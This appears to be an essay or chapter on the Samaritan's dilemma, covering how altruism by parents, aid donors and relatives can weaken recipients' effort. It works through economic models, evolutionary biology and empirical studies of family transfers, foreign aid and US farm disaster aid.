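Parents who want to reward a child's effort itself have to monitor it. *Actors in the Child Development Process*, by Del Boca, Flinn and colleagues, models parents who can pay a child to study more, but for whom checking on the child is a burden. The paper calls this scheme an internal conditional cash transfer and finds that it leads to efficient outcomes and generally raises the child's cognitive ability.

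Parents who can't see how hard their son tries can still choose how much of a bad result to cover. Suppose he earns $100 in a good year and $40 in a bad one. Effort raises his chance of a good year from 50 to 80 per cent, but he dislikes it as much as losing $9. For simplicity, suppose also that he values every dollar equally. If his parents never help, effort raises his expected income by 30 per cent of $60, or $18, so he makes it. If they cover the whole gap in bad years, effort gains him nothing. He will keep trying only if they cover at most half the gap, because effort then still gains him at least $9.

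The parents in Gatti's *Family Altruism and Incentives* face this trade-off. They may offset less of a child's bad outcome, or they may stop insuring their children altogether and promise each a fixed bequest. Gatti points out that this fits much of the evidence on bequests, which suggests that parents make up for differences in their children's earnings only partly or not at all. But parents who think it fair to treat their children equally would also leave equal bequests, so the evidence doesn't show that incentives are the reason.

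### Letting someone else decide

Buchanan suggested handing the decision to an agent, but choosing one who is harder-hearted than the benefactor is not always enough to prevent dependence. Suppose the mother hands her 80 to a trustee, who waits until her son has worked and then decides how much to give him. The trustee's altruism weight may differ from the mother's, which is 1.

| Trustee's altruism weight | Son's effort | Gift | He consumes | She consumes | Her utility |
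|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 7.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 7.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 80 | 7.60 |

The trustee with a weight of 0.5 makes things worse. He leaves the son a third of the combined money instead of half, so the son keeps less of each extra dollar he earns, but he is also poorer and needs it more. With logarithmic payoffs these effects cancel out, and the son works as little as before and gets less. The son gives up on help and supports himself only when the weight falls below about 0.45. A soft-hearted trustee with firm instructions to pay 20 and no more would serve her better than any of these, giving her a utility of 7.68.

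The economics of foreign aid has the most developed theory of such delegation. In *When is foreign aid policy credible*, Svensson (1997) argued that donors send aid partly where the poor need it most, so governments that expect aid have little incentive to improve the lives of their poor. Making aid conditional on reform would help only if the donor could commit to paying more when things go well than when they go badly. Svensson found that, without this commitment, everyone might gain if the donor tied its aid to projects or gave part of its budget to an agency less concerned about poverty.

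In *Samaritan Agents?*, Hagen (2003) showed that the best agent may instead be more averse to inequality than the donor. A donor divides a fixed budget between two countries after they have decided how much to invest. A dollar of aid adds γ to a country's consumption, and γ is lower in country L than in country H, perhaps because of corruption. The donor's aversion to inequality is η, and a higher η means that it cares more about evening out consumption. If country L raises its income by a dollar, its aid falls, and its consumption rises only by

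Π = γ_L^((1−η)/η) / (γ_L^((1−η)/η) + γ_H^((1−η)/η))

Country H keeps 1 − Π of each extra dollar it earns. If γ is 0.5 in L and 1 in H, each country keeps 50 cents when η is 1. When η is 2, L keeps 59 cents and H keeps 41.

The two shares always add up to a dollar, so a new agent can strengthen one country's incentive only by weakening the other's. Extra income in L is especially valuable because replacing a dollar of it takes two dollars of aid. A donor that cares little about inequality therefore gains from an agent that cares more, which lets L keep a larger share. Svensson's advice holds for donors that already care a lot about inequality. In Svensson's model, the countries differ only in luck, so a harder-hearted agent can strengthen both countries' incentives.

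A donor that can fix its aid in advance does better than either kind of agent. In Hagen's model, both countries invest as much as they would without aid if they know the amount is fixed, but they invest less if someone sets the amount after they invest.

Hagen calculates that in 2001 about 35 per cent of aid from the main donor countries went through charities and multilateral agencies such as the World Bank. The United States sent more than a quarter of its aid through multilateral agencies, which Hagen judges more averse to inequality than the American government. Hagen's version explains that choice more easily than Svensson's, but governments have other reasons to use these agencies. *On the Delegation of Aid Implementation to Multilateral Agencies* (2015) proposes that donors who disagree about how to distribute aid use such agencies to reward good policies more consistently.

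### When the agent wants to keep giving

Delegation works only if the agent will refuse when told to, and an aid agency may have its own reasons to pay. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, traces the problem to the separation between the people who pay for aid and the people who receive it. Voters in the donor country can see how much their government gives but not what the money achieves, so politicians compete over the size of the aid budget. Officials then have to spend it all, because parliaments may cut the next budget if money is left over.

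At Sida, the Swedish aid agency, only 2 per cent of staff interviewed said that promotion depended on how well a person's past projects had done. Many of its country departments paid out as much as 40 per cent of the year's money in the last two months. Svensson also cites data on 200 structural adjustment programmes, which lend to governments in return for economic reforms. The share of the promised money that donors paid out was not correlated with whether recipients carried out the reforms.

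Svensson attributes the last finding to donors having already set the money aside for one country and having no other use for it, though the finding would look the same if they had kept paying out of pity. Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (2004) models a government that avoids unwelcome reforms by giving a contract only to a company that will press the donor to keep giving aid.

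Svensson's remedy is for the donor to promise one sum to a group of countries and divide it according to their results, so that an official who withholds money from one country can spend it in another. In Hagen's model, countries also compete for a fixed budget, but the competition weakens their efforts because the money goes to whichever country is poorer. Pooling therefore works only if the donor divides the money by results. Another approach is to penalise the donor. *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* analyses a scheme of sanctions under which a donor pays out less for any given level of reform than it otherwise would.

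### Becoming known for refusing

A benefactor who has no trustee and cannot bind herself can still use strategic courage to build a reputation for refusing. This works only if later recipients hear of the refusal and believe that the person she turned away could have worked. If they think he was ill, they learn that she is harsh, but not that she rewards work.

Refusing help also works only if the recipient can't get it elsewhere. Svensson reports that in 2000 the median country receiving aid had 23 official donors. If all 23 gave equal amounts, a refusal by one would cost the country about 4 per cent of its aid, and the others might make up the difference. The donor that refuses suffers all the political damage, while every other donor benefits if the country reforms.

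### Telling need from idleness

The main objection to these remedies is that a rule harsh enough to deter people who could support themselves also leaves people who couldn't without help. A mother may not be able to tell the son who works too little from the son who is ill. If she refuses to help either, she does most harm to the ill son, who can't respond by going back to work.

A simple calculation shows when refusing is worse than being exploited. Let q be the share of applicants who can't support themselves, H the harm of turning one of them away, and E the loss from supporting someone who could have worked. Refusing everybody is worse than helping everybody if

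qH > (1 − q)E, or equivalently q > E / (E + H)

If E is 10 and H is 90, the dividing line is 10 per cent, so a benefactor who thinks more than one applicant in ten is helpless should accept the risk that the others will exploit her.

Now suppose that 20 applicants in 100 are helpless and an inspector judges each case correctly nine times out of ten. The inspector turns away 72 of the 80 who could work, but also 2 of the 20 who could not. The loss from helping the other 8 who could work and refusing the 2 who could not is 260, compared with 800 if the benefactor helps everybody and 1,800 if she helps nobody. But if H, the harm of turning away a helpless person, is more than 360, as it well might be if he could starve, the two wrongful refusals do more harm than the 72 correct ones prevent, and the benefactor should help all 100.

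Applicants may try to show their need by how they behave, and this can leave the poor worse off. In Lagerlöf's example, the recipient is either rich or poor, and he can save or squander his money. The giver wants to give nothing to a saver, a lot to a poor man who has squandered and a little to a rich man who has squandered. If she knew that he was poor, he would squander and get the large gift. When she doesn't know, there is an equilibrium in which the rich man squanders and the poor man saves, because if the poor man squandered too, she would take him for rich and give him little. The poor man then saves the efficient amount and gets no help. Compared with the case where she knows he is poor, his payoff falls from 3 to 2 and hers rises from 2 to 4.

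People who favour refusal can reply that the sums above assume the number of idle applicants stays at 80. Buchanan thought that benefactors looked at too short a period, and if help is easy to get, there may be more idle applicants next year. With 20 helpless people and the original harm of 90, refusing everybody becomes the better policy once there are more than 180 idle applicants. Their number would have to more than double, and refusal would still leave the 20 helpless people with nothing.

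The case for inspection is stronger when money is short, because supporting someone who could work then means refusing someone who can't. Suppose the fund can support only 50 of the 100 applicants, and the harm of a wrongful refusal is 500. If the benefactor picks 50 at random, she turns away 10 of the 20 helpless people on average. The inspector turns away 2. Inspection cuts the loss from 5,400 to 1,080, so it is worth having here, even though it would have done more harm than good with unlimited funds.

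Defenders can also point to charities that tried to find out who needed help instead of refusing everybody. The Chicago Relief and Aid Society, which Skarbek studied, managed the donations that followed the Great Fire of 1871. It investigated applicants and refused people it thought could find work. Skarbek argues that its rules were well suited to the Samaritan's dilemma, and that private organisations can design such rules whereas state relief suffers from the dilemma. But the rules depended on the investigators' judgment, and a man they wrongly judged fit for work had the same problem as the two whom the inspector turned away.

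*Gifts as Governance* (Goodman and Herzberg, 2020) examines the welfare programme of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. A local bishop decides who gets help, and the church asks recipients to work in return if they are able. The bishop lives near the families he helps and often knows who is ill and who has lost a job, which a distant office could learn only through costly checks. The work requirement makes help less attractive to people who could earn a living elsewhere, and the bishop can waive it for those who can't work. A national welfare office can copy the work requirement more easily than the bishop's knowledge, and without that knowledge it will sometimes demand work from people too ill to work.

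## Does more altruism make a group better off?

Each benefactor so far has had a fixed altruism weight and has usually been the only altruist in the group. Raising the weight or adding altruists has two opposing effects. People who care more work harder, so that they can help others and won't need help themselves. But they also give more, which makes it safer for everyone else to do less.

### Siblings who share

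Alger and Weibull (2009), in *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution*, put both effects into one model. Two siblings each choose how hard to work. Effort raises a sibling's chance of a good year, but one can have a good year while the other has a bad one. After seeing both outcomes, each can give to the other. Each maximises their own payoff plus α times the other's, and neither can commit to a gift in advance.

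With logarithmic payoffs, a lucky sibling tops up an unlucky one to a fraction α of what she keeps, and gives nothing if he already has that much. If she alone becomes more altruistic, she works harder and he works less. If both do, the effect depends on how altruistic they were to begin with. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, a bad year yields 30 per cent as much as a good one, and the table scales these outputs to 30 and 100. Its last column converts each sibling's payoff, after subtracting the burden of effort, into the guaranteed sum that would be equally good if received without effort.

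| Altruism weight of both | Chance of a good year | Gift from lucky to unlucky | Average output of each | Equivalent certain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 58% | 0 | 70.9 | 39.1 |
| 0.41 | 55% | 7.8 | 68.2 | 40.5 |
| 0.6 | 53% | 18.8 | 66.8 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 57% | 35 | 69.8 | 42.5 |

Effort falls once the siblings care enough to give, and recovers when they care a great deal. Alger and Weibull prove that this pattern holds in general. At moderate weights, the prospect of a gift weakens each sibling's incentive to exert effort by more than concern for the other strengthens it. As α approaches 1, each sibling cares about the other's losses almost as much as their own, and so has little to gain by relying on the other's help.

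The siblings' payoffs rise even where their output falls, because sharing protects them against bad luck. In the model, full altruism always gives them the highest payoff. A researcher who measured only work or income could therefore wrongly conclude that altruism had made the family worse off.

The dip in effort occurs because more altruistic siblings give larger gifts. Suppose custom requires the lucky sibling to give exactly 20, however altruistic she is. Selfish siblings then have a good year 42 per cent of the time, and fully altruistic ones 57 per cent. Alger and Weibull find that when the size of the gift is fixed, effort always rises with the siblings' altruism.

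They cite evidence for both effects. In a 1698 census of Slavonia, households whose wider family had more grain tended to grow more kinds of crop, which reduced their risk of a bad harvest. The researchers had expected the opposite, but a household that expects to help its relatives has more reason to avoid a bad harvest. In Mali, people who received more money from relatives who had moved away worked less, though the income effect alone could explain that.

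### How much altruism evolution favours

Full altruism is best for the siblings, but natural selection doesn't favour it. Under a rule proposed by the biologist William Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives spreads if rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the relative's gain and c is the helper's loss. For full siblings r is one-half, which suggests an altruism weight of one-half.

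Alger and Weibull ask which weights would survive if parents passed them on to their children. Let V(α, β) be the payoff of someone with weight α whose sibling has weight β. A population with weight α resists a rare mutant with weight α′ if

V(α, α) > ½V(α′, α) + ½V(α′, α′)

The halves appear because a mutant's sibling has an even chance of inheriting the mutation from the same parent. If everyone's effort is fixed, the stable weight is one-half, in line with Hamilton's rule, provided that siblings with that weight would give to each other. If people choose their effort, any stable weight is lower. A less altruistic mutant gives less and works less, while a more altruistic sibling works harder to make up for it. In the example above, the stable weight is about 0.41, which leaves each sibling with 40.5 instead of the 42.5 they could have had.

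In Alger and Weibull's simulations, the stable weight is lower in harsher environments, where people work harder and a selfish mutant gains more by slacking. It is higher if people tend to marry others with similar family values, because a selfish mutant is then more likely to have a selfish sibling.

### When offspring can blackmail their parents

Bergstrom and Bergstrom calculate how much an offspring can gain from Zahavi's kind of blackmail, in which it risks its own life to be fed. They model a ewe that has one lamb this year and another next year. Longer nursing makes the first lamb more likely to survive and the second less likely. Natural selection leads the first lamb to value its sibling's survival at a fraction k of its own. This fraction works like an altruism weight, and it is one-half if the lambs have the same father and one-quarter if they don't.

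Suppose that x extra weeks of nursing give the first lamb a survival chance of 0.4 + 0.08x − 0.004x² and the second a chance of 0.8 − 0.004x². The ewe raises the most lambs, 1.4 on average, by stopping after 5 extra weeks. The first lamb's inclusive fitness is highest at 6.7 extra weeks if the second is a full sibling and at 8 if it is a half-sibling.

Suppose that first lambs inherit a tendency to bleat until a wolf comes unless their mothers nurse them for 8 weeks. A ewe that gives in raises 1.33 lambs on average, while one that refuses loses the first lamb and raises at most 0.8. A lamb that could reason would not carry out the threat, but these lambs do so by instinct. Bergstrom and Bergstrom show that any length of nursing between what is best for the mother and what is best for the lamb can persist, as long as mutations change the behaviour of lambs and mothers separately. A lamb can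 extract less extra nursing the more it values its sibling.

The biologist Richard Alexander argued in 1974 that genes for exploiting parents would die out, because a selfish lamb grows up to have selfish lambs. Dawkins disputed this, and Alexander later abandoned the argument. Bergstrom and Bergstrom find that his conclusion holds if sheep inherit their lamb and mother behaviours together. A gene that makes lambs undemanding and mothers firm can then spread. Mothers with the gene may lose half of their first lambs to wolves, but only those that didn't inherit it. In the 8-week example, the gene can spread if the two behaviours have less than about a 5 per cent chance of being separated in each generation.

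### Threats that altruists won't carry out

Altruism may make agreements harder to enforce. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals. An altruist who foresees being exploited may also protect herself in a way that leaves everyone worse off.

Suppose a woman can invest in her selfish brother's market stall. The payoffs are invented.

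| What happens | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She does not invest | 0 | 0 |
| She invests and he works | 5 | 10 |
| She invests, he neglects the stall and she lets it fail | −10 | −5 |
| She invests, he neglects the stall and she rescues it | −25 | 15 |

If the sister is selfish, she will let a neglected stall fail. Her brother knows this, so he works, and both gain. If her altruism weight is above 0.75, she would rather rescue the stall than see him in debt, so he neglects it. A rescue is so expensive that she would rather not invest at all, so both get nothing. If both siblings were selfish, they would have had 5 and 10.

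A moderate weight on her brother's welfare, such as 0.5, does no harm because she would still let the stall fail. A high weight does no harm either if he cares a little about her. If his weight on her welfare is above one-sixth, he would work even if he knew she would rescue him.

The same problem can arise in repeated games. Alger and Weibull cite work by Hwang and Bowles in which more altruism can reduce contributions to a public good, because people become less willing to punish those who behaved badly.

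Dughera and Marciano (2020) are more favourable to one-sided altruism. They find that it can be a Pareto improvement even when it doesn't make egoists cooperate. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the other player gets 5. Two selfish players end up with 1 each. If one player values the other's payoff half as much as her own, she cooperates even though he doesn't. Her utility is then 2.5, compared with 1.5 if neither cooperated, and he gets 5 instead of 1.

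Both are better off by their own standards, but her own payoff has fallen from 1 to 0. It would have risen only if he had treated her better in return, as Becker's recipients do.

### When a bystander pays for someone's morality

Altruism can also harm the person it is meant to help. *Individual versus group morality* (Mohanty and Roy, 2024) builds on an example by the economist Kaushik Basu, who called this problem the "Samaritan's curse". Two players choose actions that affect a powerless bystander. A moral player adds the bystander's payoff to her own, and each player knows whether the other is moral.

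The following invented game gives the bystanders the same equilibrium payoffs as Basu's game. Ann and Ben own factories upstream of a village. Ann can produce as usual or cut back. Ben, whose factory is dirtier, can stay the same size or expand. Each cell gives the payoffs of Ann, Ben and the village, in that order.

| | Ben stays as he is | Ben expands |
|---|---|---|
| Ann produces as usual | 5, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 0 |
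| Ann cuts back | 3, 6, 8 | 2, 9, 2 |

If neither Ann nor Ben is moral, Ann produces as usual, Ben stays as he is and the village gets 4. The same happens if only Ben is moral. If only Ann is moral, she cuts back regardless of what Ben does. Ben then expands to take her customers, which halves the village's payoff to 2. If both are moral, Ann cuts back, Ben stays as he is and the village gets 8. In another of Basu's examples, where each player has three options, each additional player who becomes moral leaves the bystander worse off.

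Mohanty and Roy extend Basu's two-option game to a large population in which people meet in random pairs. If a share μ of them are moral, the bystander's average payoff is

8μ² + 2μ(1 − μ) + 4μ(1 − μ) + 4(1 − μ)² = 6μ² − 2μ + 4

This is 4 when nobody is moral, falls to about 3.83 when one person in six is, and returns to 4 when one in three is. A campaign to make people moral would therefore do harm if it changed a tenth of the population, but good if it changed half.

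Mohanty and Roy then consider games in which the bystander always does better if the two players choose the same action. If players know each other's morals, having more moral people never hurts the bystander. If players don't know, more moral people can hurt the bystander, but only when moral players are "sufficiently euphoric", meaning that each further gain to the bystander pleases them more than the last. Such players try for the bystander's best outcome even when their partner may well not join in, a gamble the bystander would refuse. The harm occurs when the share of moral people is intermediate, because hardly anyone takes the gamble when there are very few, and it usually succeeds when there are very many.

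### People who always cooperate

Some people, whom researchers call zealots, cooperate whatever others do, without weighing anyone's payoff. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (2012) found that they can raise cooperation among ordinary players in the prisoner's dilemma.

They have a more mixed effect in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if enough others also cooperate. With two players, neither gains by defecting when the other cooperates, and in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), evolution produces a population of only cooperators. In larger groups, players can free-ride. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, find that a minority of zealots helps cooperation start in such groups but lowers the level at which it settles.

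An invented example shows how both effects can arise. Each year, random groups of five villagers get the chance to repair a dyke, and the repair succeeds if at least three of the five help. A repaired dyke is worth 5 to each villager and helping costs 1, so an ordinary villager gains on average by helping if the chance that exactly two others help is more than one in five. Over time, ordinary villagers move towards whichever choice leaves them better off. The tipping point is the share of them who must already be helping before others gain by joining.

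| Zealots in each group | Tipping point | Share of ordinary villagers who end up helping | Average number of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 76% | 3.80 |
| 1 | 8% | 69% | 3.76 |
| 2 | None | 55% | 3.66 |
| 3 | No ordinary villager ever helps | 0% | 3.00 |

Without zealots, a village where few people help never repairs its dyke. Two zealots in each group are enough to prevent this, but the ordinary villagers then leave more of the work to them. Once the level of cooperation has settled, the repair succeeds about nine times in ten with up to two zealots and always with three. The village therefore loses nothing here by having fewer helpers, although it would lose if each extra helper made the dyke stronger.

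Dong and colleagues find the same combination of effects in very large populations. In smaller ones, zealots either make little difference or consistently raise cooperation.

In games where cooperating becomes less worthwhile as more people do it, *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) finds that ordinary players reduce their cooperation by as much as committed cooperators contribute. Total cooperation rises only if the committed cooperators alone contribute more than the group would have without them.

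### Making rules for people who act for one another

Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) prove in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* that designing good rules can be harder for altruistic people than for selfish ones. They assume that people reach a Berge equilibrium, a concept that the mathematician Claude Berge introduced in 1957. In an ordinary equilibrium, nobody can make themselves better off by changing their own choice, whereas in a Berge equilibrium, nobody can be made better off by the others changing their choices, even if the others all change together. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate in a Berge equilibrium.

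The planner in their model doesn't know what people want. She has a rule for which outcomes are acceptable given people's preferences, and she sets up a procedure in which everyone sends a message and the messages together determine the outcome. Whatever people's preferences are, the equilibrium outcomes must be exactly the acceptable ones. She also wants the rule to be weakly efficient, so it must never pick an outcome if everyone prefers the same alternative. Savva and colleagues prove that, if people may rank the outcomes in any order, the only such rules are dictatorial, which means they always choose one particular person's favourite.

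An example, retold here as a choice of holiday, illustrates their argument. Ida, Jon and Kay are choosing between Athens, Berlin and Cairo.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | Athens | Cairo | Berlin |
| Jon | Athens | Berlin | Cairo |
| Kay | Berlin | Cairo | Athens |

The planner wants Ida to name Jon or Kay, who then chooses, so Athens and Berlin are both acceptable. Selfish people can operate this rule. For the rule to work among people who act for one another, some equilibrium must lead to Berlin. Berlin is Ida's worst outcome, so Jon and Kay would have changed their messages if that could have got her anything better. Ida's message in that equilibrium must therefore lead to Berlin whatever the others send. By the same reasoning, Kay must have a message that always leads to Athens. If Ida and Kay both send these messages, the procedure would have to choose both cities,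 which is impossible.

Savva and colleagues also show that a planner can achieve every goal with selfish people that she can achieve with such altruists, and some goals that she can't. They call this difference an "altruism tax". It disappears in groups of two.

The theorem covers people who choose only for others and rules that must work for every possible ranking, so it doesn't show that raising α makes people harder to govern. Savva and colleagues cite work by Kucuksenel in which more altruistic preferences tend to bring the supply of public goods closer to the efficient level. They also find an exception to the theorem, which is that a planner can match strategic altruists into stable couples if everybody's worst outcome is to stay single.

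### How others respond

Whether more altruism helps a group usually depends on how the other members respond. When Ann cuts back, the combined payoff of Ann, Ben and the village rises from 14 to 17. Ben then expands, which lowers the total to 13, less than it was before Ann cut back. In the village with the dyke, one person's help makes another's more worthwhile when few people are helping, but less worthwhile when many are.

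Altruism is therefore most useful where a joint effort needs a minimum number of people to get started. But *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) found that even having many prosocial players may not help the group in weak-link games, where the best result requires everyone to make the maximum effort.

Altruism is riskier when others can do less and rely on the altruist to make up the difference, or when they cooperate only because she might refuse to help them. In those cases it matters whether they care about her too. Ben would not have expanded if he had cared about the village, and the stallholder would have worked if he had cared a little about his sister.

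## What does the evidence from people show?

Researchers can test two parts of Becker's theorem separately. The first is income pooling: parents who give to a child undo any shift of income between themselves and the child. The second is that selfish children foresee this and so act to maximize the family's total income. Buchanan's argument is harder to test because evidence supports it only if it separates the strategic effect from the income effect.

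### Do parents offset changes in income?

Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, tested income pooling with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey with data on parents and their grown children. They estimated how much more parents who were already giving money to a child would give if a dollar of income moved from the child to the parents.

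Becker's model predicts that they would give a full dollar more, whatever their altruism weight.

Altonji and colleagues found that if a child's income fell by a dollar and the parents' income rose by a dollar, the parents would give the child less than 13 cents more. About 8 cents of that came from the child being poorer and about 5 cents from the parents being richer.

A response this small removes most of the incentive in Becker's theorem. At these rates, a son who gave up $10 to bring his parents $50 would receive $3.30 more from them, so he would lose $6.70. His parents would have to gain $184 for him to break even.

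The strategic effect shrinks as well. When the mother who had 80 evened out her son's consumption and her own, each unit he earned reduced her help by half a unit, and he worked a tenth of the time. If each unit reduced her help by only 0.08 and he still received a gift of 35, he would work 0.297 of the time, close to the 0.325 he would choose if the gift were fixed.

Some altruistic parents would fail this test, though. *Testing Parental Altruism* (2000) shows that the dollar-for-dollar prediction does not hold if parents treat a child's current income as a sign of later income. Suppose that parents plan to even out everyone's spending over 20 years, and their son spends what he has each year. If they think this year's one-dollar loss will recur every year, they have to save money for later gifts, so they raise this year's gift by only about half a dollar, which is still four times the estimate.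 For the example to match the estimate, they would have to expect his later losses to be nearly twice as large as this year's.

Data on what family members consume also provide some support for altruism. Hayashi, Altonji and Kotlikoff (1991), in *Risk-Sharing, Altruism, and the Factor Structure of Consumption*, used a matched sample of parents and independent children and did not reject altruism for a subset of the families. This result is weaker than a confirmation, because a test on a small group can easily miss behavior that doesn't fit altruism.

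American parents offset far less than the donors in the experiment by Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, who cut their own gifts by most of what someone else gave. Those donors made a single decision about a child who could not respond to it, whereas parents deal with the same child for decades. Gatti's model predicts that parents who worry about their child's incentives choose to offset less. The low figure may mean that parents care less than Becker assumed, or that they have found a way to avoid Buchanan's problem. It also describes ordinary changes in income, and parents may respond much more strongly when a child can't pay the rent.

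### Do children act for the family?

Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004), in *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*, had parents and children play a public goods game in a laboratory. In such a game, each player divides some money between a private account and a common fund that benefits everyone in the group.

In a hypothetical version with four players, a token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, and 0.5 to each of the four if he puts it in the fund. A selfish child playing with strangers keeps his tokens, because he would lose 0.5 on each one he put in. If the four players are a family and the parents will even out the winnings at home, each token he puts in raises the family's total by 1 and his own share by 0.25, so the selfish child in Becker's theorem would put in all his tokens.

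Parents and children both contributed more in groups with their relatives than in groups with strangers, which fits altruism. But the children contributed less than would have maximised the family's income. *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments* describes an earlier version of the study, in which children gave less than parents and generally contributed less as they repeated the game.

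The children's behaviour contradicts the theorem's conclusion, but it doesn't show which assumption failed. A child who expects his parents not to redistribute a few dollars of winnings has no selfish reason to contribute. That expectation is correct if most parents respond as weakly as those in the American survey.

Grown children may also behave better when their parents are watching. In the experiment reported in *For Love or Reward?*, adults decided how much money to give to a parent and to a stranger, who had no say. They gave more to parents only when they had played with a stranger first and the parents had full information. The paper interprets this as a sign of strategic motives.

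That result could fit a family that trades favours, in which a child is generous because he expects thanks or a later reward. It could also fit Becker's theory, because a parent can't even out money she doesn't know about, so a selfish child gains by keeping it. I am cautious about either reading because the effect depended on the order in which people played.

### Parents who make an example of the eldest

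A parent with several children has a reason to show strategic courage, because the younger ones see how she treats the eldest. *Games Parents and Adolescents Play* (Hao, Hotz and Jin, 2008) applied this idea to dropping out of high school and having a baby as a teenager.

In one model, a strict parent would refuse to support a child who dropped out of school, a soft parent would rather support him, and the children don't know which kind they have. If a soft parent supports the eldest after he drops out, the younger ones learn that she is soft, so she may refuse in order to keep them unsure. If the children already knew she was soft, her threat to refuse would fail. They would expect her to support the youngest, because she would have no younger child left to deter, and the same reasoning would then apply to each older child in turn.

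In the paper's illustration, a soft parent loses 1.5 by refusing to support a dropout and gains 0.5 from each younger child who stays in school as a result. If she ignores the delay and expects to deter all of them, she gains overall from refusing only if she has more than three younger children. The model therefore predicts that parents will be harsher, and older children better behaved, when there are more younger siblings still to influence.

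Hao and colleagues tested this on a national survey of Americans who were 14 to 21 years old in 1979, using interviews up to 1996. Their analysis of parental support followed about 11,000 people as their younger siblings turned 18. Compared with the change for someone who had finished school, each additional sibling under 18 lowered a dropout's chance of having his parents pay at least half of his living expenses by 5.6 percentage points, and his chance of living with them by 4.5 points. For women who had given birth as teenagers, each additional sister under 18 lowered the chance of this financial support by 10.3 points and the chance of living with their parents by 9.5 points.

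Hao and colleagues found the largest effect among the best-off families, at 14 points per sibling for financial support to dropouts. These families were never short of money, so the possibility that parents with young children at home have less to spare would not explain the pattern among them. Among families that were always poor, the effect was about 2 points and could have been chance. This also fits the theory, since parents with no money to give cannot withhold it.

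College attendance could also explain the pattern. Parents often support a student in her early twenties, while her siblings are still at home, and stop when she graduates. Dropouts don't go to college, so the gap in support between the two groups would be widest while siblings are still at home, even if parents didn't care about their own reputations. Controlling for age removes this problem only if age affects support for both groups in the same way.

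The evidence on the children's own behaviour is thinner. Large families have more dropouts, partly because they tend to be poorer, so Hao and colleagues compared siblings within 2,283 families. Each additional younger sibling lowered a child's chance of dropping out by 3 percentage points, in a sample where 21 per cent dropped out. Most of the effect came from children with at least three younger siblings, who were 10.6 points less likely to drop out than those with none. The effect on teenage births was 1.7 points and could have been chance. Within a family, the children with more younger siblings are also the older ones, who may do better at school because they had more of their parents' attention when they were small.

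### Farmers who expect a bailout

American farmers can buy crop insurance, and the government pays about two-thirds of the premiums. Congress has also approved disaster aid for them after losses happened. In 1994 it tried to end this aid by restricting emergency spending on crops and requiring farmers who received other support to take basic insurance. Congress dropped the insurance requirement a year later and restored the emergency spending in 1998. Farmers received some disaster aid in every year from 1990 to 2010.

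Deryugina and Kirwan (2016), in *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?*, used data on 2,916 counties between 1990 and 2011 to estimate how expecting this aid affects farmers' decisions. Counties that receive more aid also buy slightly more insurance, but this simple comparison is misleading because a drought can increase both, and farmers who accept aid often have to buy insurance for the next year or two.

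Deryugina and Kirwan therefore looked for changes in aid that were unrelated to farming. They reasoned that politicians use aid to court voters who are loyal to neither main party, and they used the share of voters who had backed a third-party candidate for president to estimate how common such voters were. When that share rose by one standard deviation, a county's disaster aid rose by about a third.

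When politics raised expected aid by 10 per cent, farmers spent 2 per cent less of their own money on insurance. For a county with average aid and premiums, that is about $13,000 less on premiums for $46,000 more in aid. Over the full period, farmers insured as many acres as before but chose less generous policies. From 1996 onwards, they also insured fewer acres.

Some of this effect would occur even if the aid were a fixed sum paid in bad years, because such a sum partly replaces insurance. But the rules also reduce aid to farmers who insure themselves well. A farmer's crop, insurance payout and aid together can't exceed 95 per cent of what he expected to earn. Suppose he expected 100 and loses 60, and the aid formula would give him 15. If his policy guarantees him 65, he gets the full 15 and ends up with 80. If it guarantees him 85, he gets only 10, which brings him to the limit of 95.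 Uptake of the most generous policies, covering 80 to 90 per cent, fell by about 12 per cent for a 10 per cent rise in expected aid, far more than for any other kind. This pattern is consistent with the strategic effect, but farmers might also have given up these policies simply because they needed less cover.

The effect on farming itself is better evidence for Buchanan. A typical aid programme starts paying when a farmer's yield falls below 65 per cent of its usual level, and covers the shortfall at 60 per cent of the market price. Below that level, he loses 60 cents of aid for each extra dollar's worth of crops he saves. The prospect of losing aid gives him a reason to use less fertiliser, while being richer gives him little reason to do so. For a 10 per cent rise in expected aid, spending on fertiliser fell by 1.2 per cent, spending on farm labour by 0.6 per cent and yields by 0.3 per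 cent.

Revenue from crop sales fell by 3.5 per cent, which is hard to explain by such a small fall in yields. The yield figure already accounts for farmers switching to cheaper crops among the eight main ones. Farmers may have harvested less land or changed what they grew outside those eight, but the voting measure may also reflect other problems in farming. Deryugina and Kirwan tested for this by excluding counties where agriculture ever provided more than 5 per cent of jobs. Most results barely changed, although the fall in labour spending was no longer statistically significant.

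### Floods, storms and foreign aid

Homeowners appear to respond to disaster aid in a similar way. Deryugina and Kirwan describe a 2015 study by Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky that also used political differences to isolate changes in aid. After a year of higher aid, people bought less flood cover, but the number of policyholders did not fall. The drop in cover may again combine both effects, since someone who expects a grant needs less insurance even if the grant doesn't depend on their coverage.

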